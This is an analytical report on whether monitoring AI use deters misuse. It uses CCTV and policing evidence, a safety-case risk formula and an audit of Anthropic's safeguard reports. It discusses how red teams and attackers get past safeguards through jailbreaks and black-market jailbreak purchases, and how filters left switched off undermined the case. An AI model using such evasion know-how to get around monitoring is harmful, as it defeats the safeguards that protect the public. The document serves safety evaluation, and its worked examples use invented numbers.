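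Reviewers average the logarithms of the studies' ratios, giving more weight to precise studies. The simplest weight is 1 ÷ v, where v is the square of the standard error. This assumes that cameras have the same true effect everywhere. Random-effects pooling instead estimates how much the true effects vary between places (τ², or tau squared) and uses a weight of 1 ÷ (v + τ²).

Suppose a large study (v = 0.01) finds a 10% fall in crime and a small one (v = 0.04) finds a 40% fall. With the simple weights, the large study gets 80% of the weight and the average is a 17% fall. If τ² is 0.06, the large study's share drops to 59% and the average becomes a 24% fall. The 24% is an average of true effects that differ from place to place, so it is a poor prediction for any one place.

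Random-effects pooling gives small studies more weight than fixed-effect pooling does, and small studies are the most prone to publication bias. If ten towns each evaluate a useless camera scheme, two or three may see crime fall by chance, and those are the towns most likely to publish. Reviewers try to correct for this by searching for unpublished work. That would be harder in a review of AI monitoring, because the companies that hold the data also decide which results to publish.

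### Four decades of security cameras

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, updated the earlier review by Welsh and Farrington. They found 80 evaluations, 76 of which had usable figures, including 34 from the UK and 24 from the United States. According to McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention*, about 55% of the studies came from outside the published literature, which should limit publication bias. Every study had to compare an area that got cameras with one that didn't, before and after the cameras were installed, and each area needed at least 20 crimes before installation.

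On average, crime fell by 13% relative to the comparison areas, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 18%. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* explains that the effect varied widely by setting. Crime fell by 37% in car parks and 12% in residential areas. The 33 evaluations in city and town centres showed no significant effect overall. Only two of the ten in housing complexes found a significant fall, and none of the four on public transport did.

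Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, give the ratios behind many of these results. The table converts them to percentages.

| Evaluations | Number | Average change in crime | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | −37% | −58% to −5% |
| Drug crime | 6 | −20% | −35% to −1% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% | −25% to −2% |
| Property crime | 22 | −14% | −24% to −2% |
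| Violent crime | 29 | −5% | −14% to +5% |
| Cameras that someone watches live | 54 | −15% | −21% to −7% |
| Cameras that only record | At most 22 | −2% | −7% to +5% |
| Cameras alone | 36 | −8% | −15% to +1% |
| Cameras with one other measure | 26 | −7% | −15% to +2% |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | −34% | −47% to −18% |

Gaffney and colleagues themselves put the overall fall at 10%. They got this figure by treating the ratio as an odds ratio and converting it through another scale, which is the kind of confusion Wilson's article describes.

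The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that, of the 50 evaluations that could check for displacement, six found it and 15 found diffusion of benefits. These results are somewhat more encouraging than those of the wider reviews in the section on displacement.

The live-watching result looks like the most useful one for AI, since it suggests that recording people has little effect unless somebody is paying attention. However, some of the gap between watched and unwatched cameras may come from differences between countries. None of the British evaluations involved cameras that only recorded, and British schemes did better in general, with an average fall of 21%. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance notes no significant effect in the United States.

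The 34% for combined schemes has a similar weakness, because the other measures included lighting, guards and fencing that might have reduced crime without any cameras.

The results also vary a great deal. Gaffney and colleagues report that chance does not explain 86% of the variation between studies. If we treat the studies as about equally precise, a rough calculation from this figure implies that the true effect in a new location could be anything from a 50% rise to a 50% fall. If Marchant is right about overdispersion, some of the apparent variation is noise.

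### Reasons to doubt the 13%

Assessments of Piza and colleagues' review disagree. 3ie, an organisation that funds and collects evaluations, rates confidence in the review as "low" in its evidence map, and Gaffney and colleagues gave it the same rating using a standard checklist. The review doesn't list the characteristics of its studies, assess each one's risk of bias, or report whether two people screened the studies independently. The College of Policing, by contrast, calls the evidence for an overall reduction "very strong", mainly because of the review's thorough search and sound statistics. Both judgements are defensible, but careful averaging can't correct weaknesses in the underlying studies.

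The main weakness of camera evaluations is that towns don't choose camera sites at random. Suppose a street that usually has 400 thefts a year has 500, gets cameras as a result, and then returns to 400. The evaluation will show a 20% fall that would have happened without the cameras, an effect known as regression to the mean. The bias can also go the other way if whatever raised crime continues to raise it after the cameras are installed. An AI provider that tightens monitoring after a spike in misuse would have the same problem measuring the effect.

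Leeds City Council expected new street lights to cut night-time crime by 20%, relying partly on research that used the same before-and-after method as the camera studies. Marchant and Norman (2025), in *To Determine if Changing to White Light Street Lamps Reduces Crime*, followed 107 areas of the city week by week while nearly 80,000 lamps were installed. They estimated a 2% rise in crime after dark, with an interval from a 3% fall to a 7% rise. This result should lower confidence in averages built from simple comparisons of two areas, though it doesn't show that cameras fail.

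Police records cause a different error, because cameras help the police find out about crime. In Cambridge, recorded crime fell by 14% in the area with cameras and 27% in the comparison area, which makes the cameras look harmful. But in surveys, the share of people who said they had been victims rose by three percentage points in both areas. A study of several British towns found that cameras seemed to do harm when measured by police records and good when measured by hospital emergency department records. This error may make the 13% too low, while the previous one may make it too high, and nobody knows which is bigger.

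The average effect has also shrunk as studies accumulated. In 2008 Welsh and Farrington had 41 usable evaluations and found that crime fell by 16% overall and by 51% in car parks. Early evaluations may have covered unusually promising schemes. Effects can fade over time too. In Hartlepool, car thefts fell by 59% in car parks with cameras and 16% in those without, but the evaluator, Nick Tilley, observed that this advantage clearly declined.

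The 13% figure is not an estimate of deterrence, because cameras can also reduce crime by leading to arrests, bringing guards to a fight, or attracting more passers-by. The College of Policing points out that the studies did not test any of these explanations.

### Studies with stronger designs

Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, reviewed only randomised trials and natural experiments, and found seven. Those that measured total crime on city streets and in central underground stations found that it fell by 24% to 28%. A randomised trial in commuter car parks found no reduction.

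Cameras did well in city centres and badly in car parks, which is nearly the reverse of what Piza and colleagues report. Alexandrie suggests that nobody was watching the car park cameras in the trial, or that earlier studies had overestimated the effect there. In the 2008 review, all six car park schemes had come with other measures such as lighting or guards. The successful street schemes were also newer and had better cameras. Seven studies are too few to choose between these explanations, but the car park figure of 37% no longer looks like a safe benchmark.

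Only one of the seven studies, in Uruguay, checked crime across the whole city. Crime did fall in the monitored areas, but an increase elsewhere completely offset the fall. Most of the other studies would have missed this increase because they looked for displacement only near the monitored areas.

Another study, from Medellín, Colombia, comes closest to isolating deterrence. In the version published in 2021, Santiago Gómez, Daniel Mejía and Santiago Tobón report that arrests fell along with crime and that the city had not increased its capacity to watch the cameras. If the cameras had reduced crime by getting offenders jailed, arrests should have risen.

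### Hot-spot policing

A second body of evidence, with many more randomised trials, comes from hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few streets where crime is most common. Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 78 tests in 2019 and found that 62 reported a noteworthy reduction in crime. In crime prevention generally, weaker studies tend to find bigger effects, but Alexandrie notes that an earlier review by Braga found the opposite for hot spots.

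Criminologists still argue about the size of the effect. Braga's team measured effects in standard deviations, and their 2019 average was small. Braga and David Weisburd later recalculated it with a ratio of counts like the one above and got a fall of about 16%. The results of a very large trial in Bogotá were less encouraging. Christopher Blattman and colleagues randomly assigned extra patrols and city services to 1,919 streets, and reported in 2021 that property crime seemed to move to neighbouring streets. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2% or 3%.

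Police patrols are a worse model for AI monitoring than cameras, because an officer on the spot can stop a crime and arrest someone. Still, studies of patrols and cameras find similar average effects on the watched streets and raise similar doubts about the effects across the whole city.

### From cameras to chatbots

Findings about security cameras don't transfer reliably even between countries. *Kameraövervakningens effekter* (2015), a Swedish overview, argued that much of the research was too specific to particular places and old analogue systems to apply elsewhere. Applying findings from car parks to chatbots is a much bigger step, since the two settings differ in at least six ways.

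A surveillance camera is visible during a crime, and many schemes add signs or flashing lights. AI monitoring is normally invisible, and providers disclose it in terms that users probably haven't read, which suggests that it deters less than cameras do. ChatGPT's new warnings are an exception because they appear during an attempt at misuse.

How much monitoring deters misuse could depend on how anonymous the user is. A camera may capture a face that no one can identify, whereas an AI provider may hold a verified identity, a payment card and a full written record of the user's requests. Monitoring might therefore deter a paying customer more than a camera would, but it should deter someone using a stolen account less.

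The consequences of getting caught misusing AI are quick but usually mild, typically a refusal or a ban. Research on surveillance cameras suggests that the response to offences affects how well monitoring deters them. In Stockholm, cameras reduced crime in central underground stations but not in suburban ones, possibly because guards and police were closer to the central ones.

CrimeSolutions' *Police-Monitored Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Cameras in Newark, New Jersey* rates the city's cameras as ineffective, even though police watched them live. Researchers then ran a randomised trial in which some of the cameras got an additional operator and two patrol cars that only responded to what the operator saw. They found sizeable reductions in crime, but much less change in drug activity. Most AI monitoring resembles Newark's cameras before the trial, which again suggests a smaller effect.

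A chatbot user can switch to another service far more easily than a car thief can move to another area. This suggests that monitoring AI use reduces total misuse less than surveillance reduces total car theft, though the reduction on the monitored service itself may be larger.

The effect of planning on deterrence is harder to judge. Cameras seem to work better against theft than against violence, perhaps because people in a fight don't stop to think about who is watching. Typing a request takes a little thought, so people who misuse AI casually may be at least as easy to deter as thieves. People who plan carefully will also think about the risk, but they can use the time to find a way around the monitoring.

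The last difference is the type of harm. Online fraud is done for money and happens often, so the 14% figure for property crime is a reasonable comparison. The studies cover nothing comparable to helping someone build a weapon. The violent crimes they include are the ordinary kind that police record in a town centre, and the average effect on those was indistinguishable from zero.

### A starting range for common misuse

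For common misuse such as fraud, an analyst could start by assuming that monitoring deters between 0% and 20% of attempts on the monitored service, compared with no monitoring. The 8% for cameras alone is a fairer guide than the overall 13%, which includes schemes with guards and new lighting. Logging with occasional review is most like a camera that only records (2%), and frequent review with quick action is most like a camera that somebody watches (15%). Most of the differences above suggest a smaller effect for AI, so the lower half of the range seems more likely.

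This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. Camera schemes varied so much that a particular service could easily fall outside it. If the provider runs a decent trial of its own, that result should replace the range. On-screen warnings are a separate case because the decoy-website experiment, which found a 28% reduction, is closer evidence for them than any camera study. If 40% of the attempts that disappear from the service move to other models, as in the displacement example, the estimated reduction in total misuse falls to between 0% and 12%.

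The range is useful mainly for planning. The template's invented claim of a reduction of at least 20% now looks ambitious. A trial designed to detect a 20% fall would probably miss a true effect of 10%.

These reviews don't show how much surveillance deters determined attackers. Camera evaluations count common crimes, so a handful of determined offenders could respond in any way with little effect on the result. Suppose an area has 1,000 crimes, 10 of them by such people, and cameras reduce the other 990 by 13%. Total crime falls by 12.9% if the determined offenders ignore the cameras, and by 13.9% if they all give up. No study in these reviews could tell those two outcomes apart, but a safety case about mass harm depends on which one occurs.

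## Using the estimate in a safety case

A provider that has estimated how much its monitoring deters misuse must still calculate how this affects the harm its model could do. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives a method for this. It leaves out deterrence, but its formula shows where an estimate would go and how much difference it would make.

### How the example safety case works

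The developer in the example wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. Experts first write harmful requests that represent one route to a disaster. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get answers to them. Its members can word the requests as they like, consult other AI models and buy jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards). Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The developer gets a curve for each red team member that shows requests completed against time spent.

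Bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. This test produces the time penalty described in the section on stating the claim. Testers can't legally use stolen documents, so experts adjust the time penalty to account for illegal methods.

The developer also has to estimate how long attackers would persist. Clymer and colleagues' "attempts" of more than two weeks can also happen without AI, so we will call them projects, to distinguish them from misuse attempts on a model. The annual risk is

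R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of projects a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that a project of length t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time attackers will invest. The integral is an average chance of success, with each length of project weighted by the share of attackers who would spend that long. The table works it out for three lengths, with invented numbers.

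| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5.8% | 16% | 11% |
| Weighted average | | 1% | 4% | 2% |

With 100 projects a year, we would expect one success without AI, four with the unprotected model and two with the safeguarded one. The safeguarded model's uplift is the one additional expected success a year, multiplied by D.

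The last column of the table comes from the red-team results. An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q of them a month takes r/Q months with the unprotected model. Safeguards add E(r), the time spent evading them, but the chance of success at the end is the same:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the success curve for the unprotected model and p_post is the curve for the safeguarded one. In the table, evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the project, so a 12-month project with the safeguarded model is as likely to succeed as a six-month project with the unprotected one.

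The paper's formula for the risk without AI appears to contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, but by the paper's definitions it should use p_none, the success curve without AI. As printed, the formula gives a risk without AI of four successes in our example, and an uplift of minus two for the safeguarded model. Because safeguards can only slow attackers down in the paper's framework, the uplift could never be above zero, however dangerous the assistant was.

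### Where deterrence would enter

Deterrence could lower a by leading fewer people to start a project. It could also shift f toward shorter projects, since people may stop sooner if every extra week increases the risk of discovery. Clymer and colleagues include neither effect, because they assume a fixed number of projects a year and let the assistant affect risk only through the time a project takes. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

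*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute of the paper it worked on, describes the model as estimating how far safeguards "dissuade" misuse. In the formula, dissuaded attackers are those who run out of time. The example developer also reports its worst users to the police, but the formula has no term for the fear this might cause. Red-team tests couldn't measure that fear, because testers have permission to attack the AI model and no reason to expect to be reported.

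Changing f can matter as much as changing a. Suppose monitoring leads half of the 12-month attackers in the table to stop after three months. There are still 100 projects, but expected successes fall from 2.0 to 1.55. The effect of lowering a depends on which attackers give up. Expected successes fall from 2.0 to 1.95 if ten one-month attackers give up, but to 0.9 if all ten 12-month attackers do.

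Someone who would have attempted an attack without AI has little reason to give up because a chatbot company keeps logs, since they can avoid the chatbot. The people who give up entirely are more likely to be those who considered an attack only because AI made it look feasible. Holding a fixed leaves these people out. Suppose the model attracts 20 extra attackers, which raises the total from 100 to 120 and expected successes from 2.0 to 2.4. If monitoring then deters exactly those 20, expected successes return to 2.0. A developer who subtracted those 20 from the original 100 would get 1.6 and claim a benefit that didn't exist.

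Anthropic evidently thinks the number of attackers can change. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it withholds details of the threats it has prioritised to avoid making attempted misuse more likely.

### Adding displacement

Now suppose that all 100 attackers would start a project anyway. Each has a 2% chance of success with the monitored model, 1.5% with a substitute model and 1% without AI. If monitoring drives away 20 of them and all 20 give up, expected successes fall from 2.0 to 1.6. If 10 of the 20 switch models and the other 10 go on without AI, they add back 0.15 and 0.10, so the total falls only to 1.85. In general,

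successes = N × [(1 − d) × p_m + d × (s × p_s + w × p_0)]

where N is the number of attackers and d is the share that monitoring drives away. Of those who leave, a share s switch models and a share w go on without AI. The chances of success are p_m with the monitored model, p_s with the substitute and p_0 without AI.

| Invented case | Expected successes | Change from 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 leave and all give up | 1.60 | −20% |
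| 20 leave and all go on without AI | 1.80 | −10% |
| 20 leave, 10 switch and 10 go on without AI | 1.85 | −7.5% |
| 20 leave and all switch | 1.90 | −5% |
| 20 leave and all give up, but each had only a 0.5% chance | 1.90 | −5% |
| 4 leave, 2 switch and 2 go on without AI | 1.97 | −1.5% |
| 20 leave, 10 switch to a substitute with a 3% chance and 10 go on without AI | 2.00 | None |
| 20 leave and all switch to a substitute with a 3% chance | 2.20 | +10% |

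The same 20 departures can reduce expected successes by a fifth or increase them by a tenth. They increase expected successes when the monitored model's filters would have stopped most people and the substitute has no filters (see the section on displacement).

A percentage also depends on the provider's baseline. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic distinguishes the risk its models add on top of other developers' models from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. In our example, if everyone would otherwise use the substitute, there would be 1.5 successes, and the monitored model adds 0.5. Cutting the total from 2.0 to 1.85 removes 30% of the successes the model adds, 15% of those added relative to a world without AI, and 7.5% of all successes. A provider could truthfully quote any of these figures, so it has to state its baseline in the safety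 case.

### Extrapolating from common misuse

Nobody can measure deterrence of catastrophic misuse directly. Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have so far been rare, with limited casualties, so a trial would need more misusers than exist. The cases a provider catches can't replace a trial. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports on five cases of biological research that could have had harmful uses, but these were selected and don't show how many there were in total. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* adds that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so even a full count of caught cases may miss the attackers who matter most.

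An analyst could measure deterrence of fraud instead and assume that

effect on catastrophic misuse = k × effect on common misuse

Nobody has measured k, and setting it at 1 assumes that someone planning a mass killing is as likely as a fraudster to know about the monitoring, believe it would catch them, and care about the consequences. It also assumes that those who leave are as capable as those who stay, and that both groups have equally good alternatives.

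One could reasonably argue that k is above 1. Anthropic expects a non-expert making a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each of 50 requests had an independent 5% chance of detection, there would be a 92% chance of detecting at least one. Someone who understood this would have more reason to fear detection than a person asking a single question. But the chances may not be independent, because a disguise that works once may well work 50 times. Anthropic also admits that a person might get a usable plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

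A provider can test part of the extrapolation by measuring whether deterrence weakens as misusers become more determined. It could compare one-off requests, fraud by people who had already received a warning, and sustained efforts to build malware. If the deterrent effects were 20%, 8% and 2% respectively, the provider would struggle to justify assuming 20% for someone prepared to kill thousands. If all three were about 20%, the extrapolation would be more plausible, but it would still be about people nobody had studied.

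### When to count deterrence as zero

For catastrophic misuse, a safety case should count deterrence as zero in its main estimate unless it includes evidence about people similar to the attackers it covers. It should also start from zero for common misuse if users don't know about the monitoring, the attackers mostly use stolen accounts, or the provider keeps too little of the traffic to act on it.

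Suppose the developer may not release a model with more than 1.9 expected successes. The model fails with no deterrence (2.0) and passes with the mixed displacement in the table (1.85), so the decision depends on an effect that nobody has measured for these attackers. If the limit were 2.5, the model would pass either way and the deterrence estimate would matter little.

Crediting monitoring with deterrence it doesn't provide can also make people less safe. A developer with a limit of 1.6 expected successful attacks might believe that monitoring deters 20 of 100 would-be attackers, and loosen its filters until each of the other 80 has a 2% chance of success. If all 100 in fact go ahead, the expected number of successes is 2.0, which is 25% over the limit.

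Assuming zero benefit from deterrence can still understate the risk if monitoring pushes attackers toward a more dangerous substitute, because counting only those who stay leaves out the extra harm. A careful analyst should set the benefit at zero but include any plausible increase in harm from displacement.

If deterrence is real, a company that counts it as zero may spend its money on the wrong safeguards. Suppose a filter upgrade would cut the expected number of successful misuse attempts from 2.0 to 1.9, and a monitoring notice costing the same would cut it to 1.6. The company would buy the upgrade because it assumes the notice has no effect. Clymer and colleagues make a related point when they warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

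Anthropic's treatment of offline monitoring, in which classifiers analyse conversations after they end, shows how this could happen. Anthropic said in its February 2026 report that it had given this monitoring less emphasis because it hadn't found it "actionable enough to prioritize", which is a judgement about detection. The classifiers probably deterred hardly anyone, because few users can have known much about them, but the company would have reached the same conclusion if they had deterred thousands.

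A provider can deal with both problems by publishing two estimates, one that leaves out deterrence and one that includes its best estimate of deterrence. It would use the first to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the second to decide how to divide its budget or which trial to run next.

### An audit of Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) gives outsiders an argument they can check. Anthropic published it to show that its safeguards made its models difficult enough to misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not set a numerical limit on this risk because it thought nobody could quantify it using solid real-world statistics.

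The argument is mainly about how difficult the safeguards make misuse, as is most of the evidence. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, taking at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. In a separate trial, 24 people without biology experience had to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Those who used a jailbreak on a safeguarded model did no better than those with only the internet, while those with an unprotected model did much better. The challenge used earlier filters than the ones Anthropic deployed, and each group in the trial had only eight people, but readers can see what Anthropic tested and how.

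Deterrence appears in one of the less likely routes to harm, in which an attacker buys a private jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic considers it unlikely that all the necessary conditions would be met. Someone would have to find a jailbreak well before the company's paid testers and the public did, and would probably have to sell it only to people who kept it secret. The attacker would have to be among the buyers and accept "the additional risk of detection" that comes with the purchase.

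The report cites no evidence for the detection step. The most relevant fact it includes is that Anthropic pays specialist companies to watch black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. This doesn't show that anyone identifies the buyers, that buyers know about the risk, or that the risk deters them. The trade in stolen keys and criminal AI services described earlier suggests that many buyers are not deterred, although most of them probably wanted help with fraud or hacking rather than weapons.

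The detection step contributes little to the argument. Suppose the other conditions have a 2% chance of all being met, and fear of detection would stop half of the buyers. The route then has a 1% chance, or 2% without the detection step. Anthropic's overall conclusion could still hold without that step, because Anthropic thinks publicly available jailbreaks are a bigger danger and relies on the difficulty of jailbreaking and on quick repairs to address them.

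To support the step, Anthropic could measure buyers' actual risk of being caught by hiring testers to try to buy jailbreaks, then checking how many testers the monitoring companies noticed and could identify. Interviews with people convicted of buying criminal AI services could help establish the perceived risk, though they would miss buyers who were never caught.

### What changed in later reports

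Anthropic kept the detection step in February 2026 and again cited no evidence for it. The only change was that the attacker would now face the risk that comes with a "potentially significant" purchase.

Anthropic revised other parts of the argument as evidence came in. In 2025, it thought an attacker was unlikely to find a powerful private jailbreak on their own. In 2026, it called this "plausible", but noted that extensive testing had found only a limited number of such jailbreaks. It also admitted that fixing them had taken longer than it had hoped.

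One new finding makes the detection step look weaker. The monitoring companies found no universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most questions in a subject) in the private spaces they tried to enter. Anthropic couldn't tell whether there were none or the companies had failed to get in. If they had failed, they were unlikely to detect buyers in those spaces.

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says the report's discussion of filters mostly repeats earlier reports, so the commentary doesn't establish whether the detection step is still there. Mowshowitz reports that the company rated biological risk as "low, but not negligible". In February, the rating was "very low but not negligible".

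The August report also revealed a much bigger problem with the argument than the detection step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback. About 50,000 people used these platforms, and many of the outside firms that vetted them couldn't have screened out even some of the attackers Anthropic worries about. The evidence about how hard the filters were to get past did not apply to these people.

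This failure is also the best reason to want some deterrence. Filters stop working when somebody misconfigures them, but fear of detection can persist as long as misusers don't know that anything is wrong. The contractors may well have expected Anthropic to read their conversations, since the platforms existed to collect feedback, but that doesn't show that anyone was deterred. Even if none of the 50,000 had attempted misuse, the true rate could be as high as 60 per million by the rule of three.

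### The UK principles for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The Institute recommends that outside parties help gather or check the evidence.

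The Institute's summary of the principles doesn't mention deterrence. Its examples of evidence, which include red-team exercises, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks, all concern the results of attempts to get past a safeguard. The Institute also suggests turning a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent them "from being able to" do so. Deterrence can't meet such a requirement, because a deterred person is still able to misuse the model.

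Companies often describe monitoring in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the goal of monitoring is to identify attackers and respond in time to prevent severe harm. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic describes offline monitoring as useful for finding jailbreaks and measuring how often its filters fail or block harmless requests.

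A developer could still fit a deterrence claim into the five steps. The requirement would be a maximum number of misuse attempts by a specified group, and the evidence would include a trial or a natural experiment. Reassessing the claim regularly would be particularly important, because users may gradually learn that the risk of being caught is lower than they thought.

### Grading the evidence

Someone outside the company should judge how good such evidence is. Anthropic (2026) explains that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of Risk Reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on what a review should contain. The scale below could help a reviewer grade a claim that monitoring deters misuse.

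| Grade | Evidence | Questions for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assertion | Who is supposed to be deterred, and by what consequence? Does the safety case still pass without this claim? |
| 1 | Signs that users know about the monitoring and expect it to catch misuse | Did anyone ask the people most likely to attempt misuse? Does the expected penalty matter to them? |
| 2 | Studies of other settings, such as cameras or decoy websites | How do the people, penalties and alternatives differ? Did the study separate deterrence from blocking and removal? |
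| 3 | Misuse before and after a change on the provider's own service | Did the detector stay the same? Was misuse already falling, or unusually high, before the change? |
| 4 | The same, with a comparison group | Were the trends parallel? Did a placebo test find an effect where there should be none? Could misusers have moved into the comparison group? |
| 5 | A randomised test on the service | Did it observe enough misusers? Could people with several accounts have been in both groups? Did bans or better hiding cause the fall? Did the effect last? |
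| 6 | A randomised test that also tracks displacement | Which substitutes did it cover? How much harm could people do with them? What would the result be if everyone who disappeared had moved to a private model? |

MITRE's statement that logging can discourage attackers is grade 0, and so is Anthropic's detection step. The decoy-website trial and the camera reviews provide grade 2 evidence about AI. Nothing published about monitoring of AI use seems to reach a higher grade.

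Evidence below grade 4 can help a provider plan a trial but shouldn't lower the main estimate of risk. A good study at grade 4 or 5 could support a claim about the monitored service. A claim about total harm also needs information about where people went after leaving the service, and even then a reviewer should use the cautious end of each range. Suppose a grade 6 trial finds that a notice reduces fraud attempts on the service by 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 33%, and that between 30% and 70% of the lost attempts move to other models that are just as useful. The net fall is 10% using the middle values, but 1.5% if the notice reduces attempts by 5% and 70% of those move elsewhere.

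The grade also depends on whom the claim is about. A trial that is grade 6 evidence about fraudsters is only grade 2 evidence about someone planning a pandemic.
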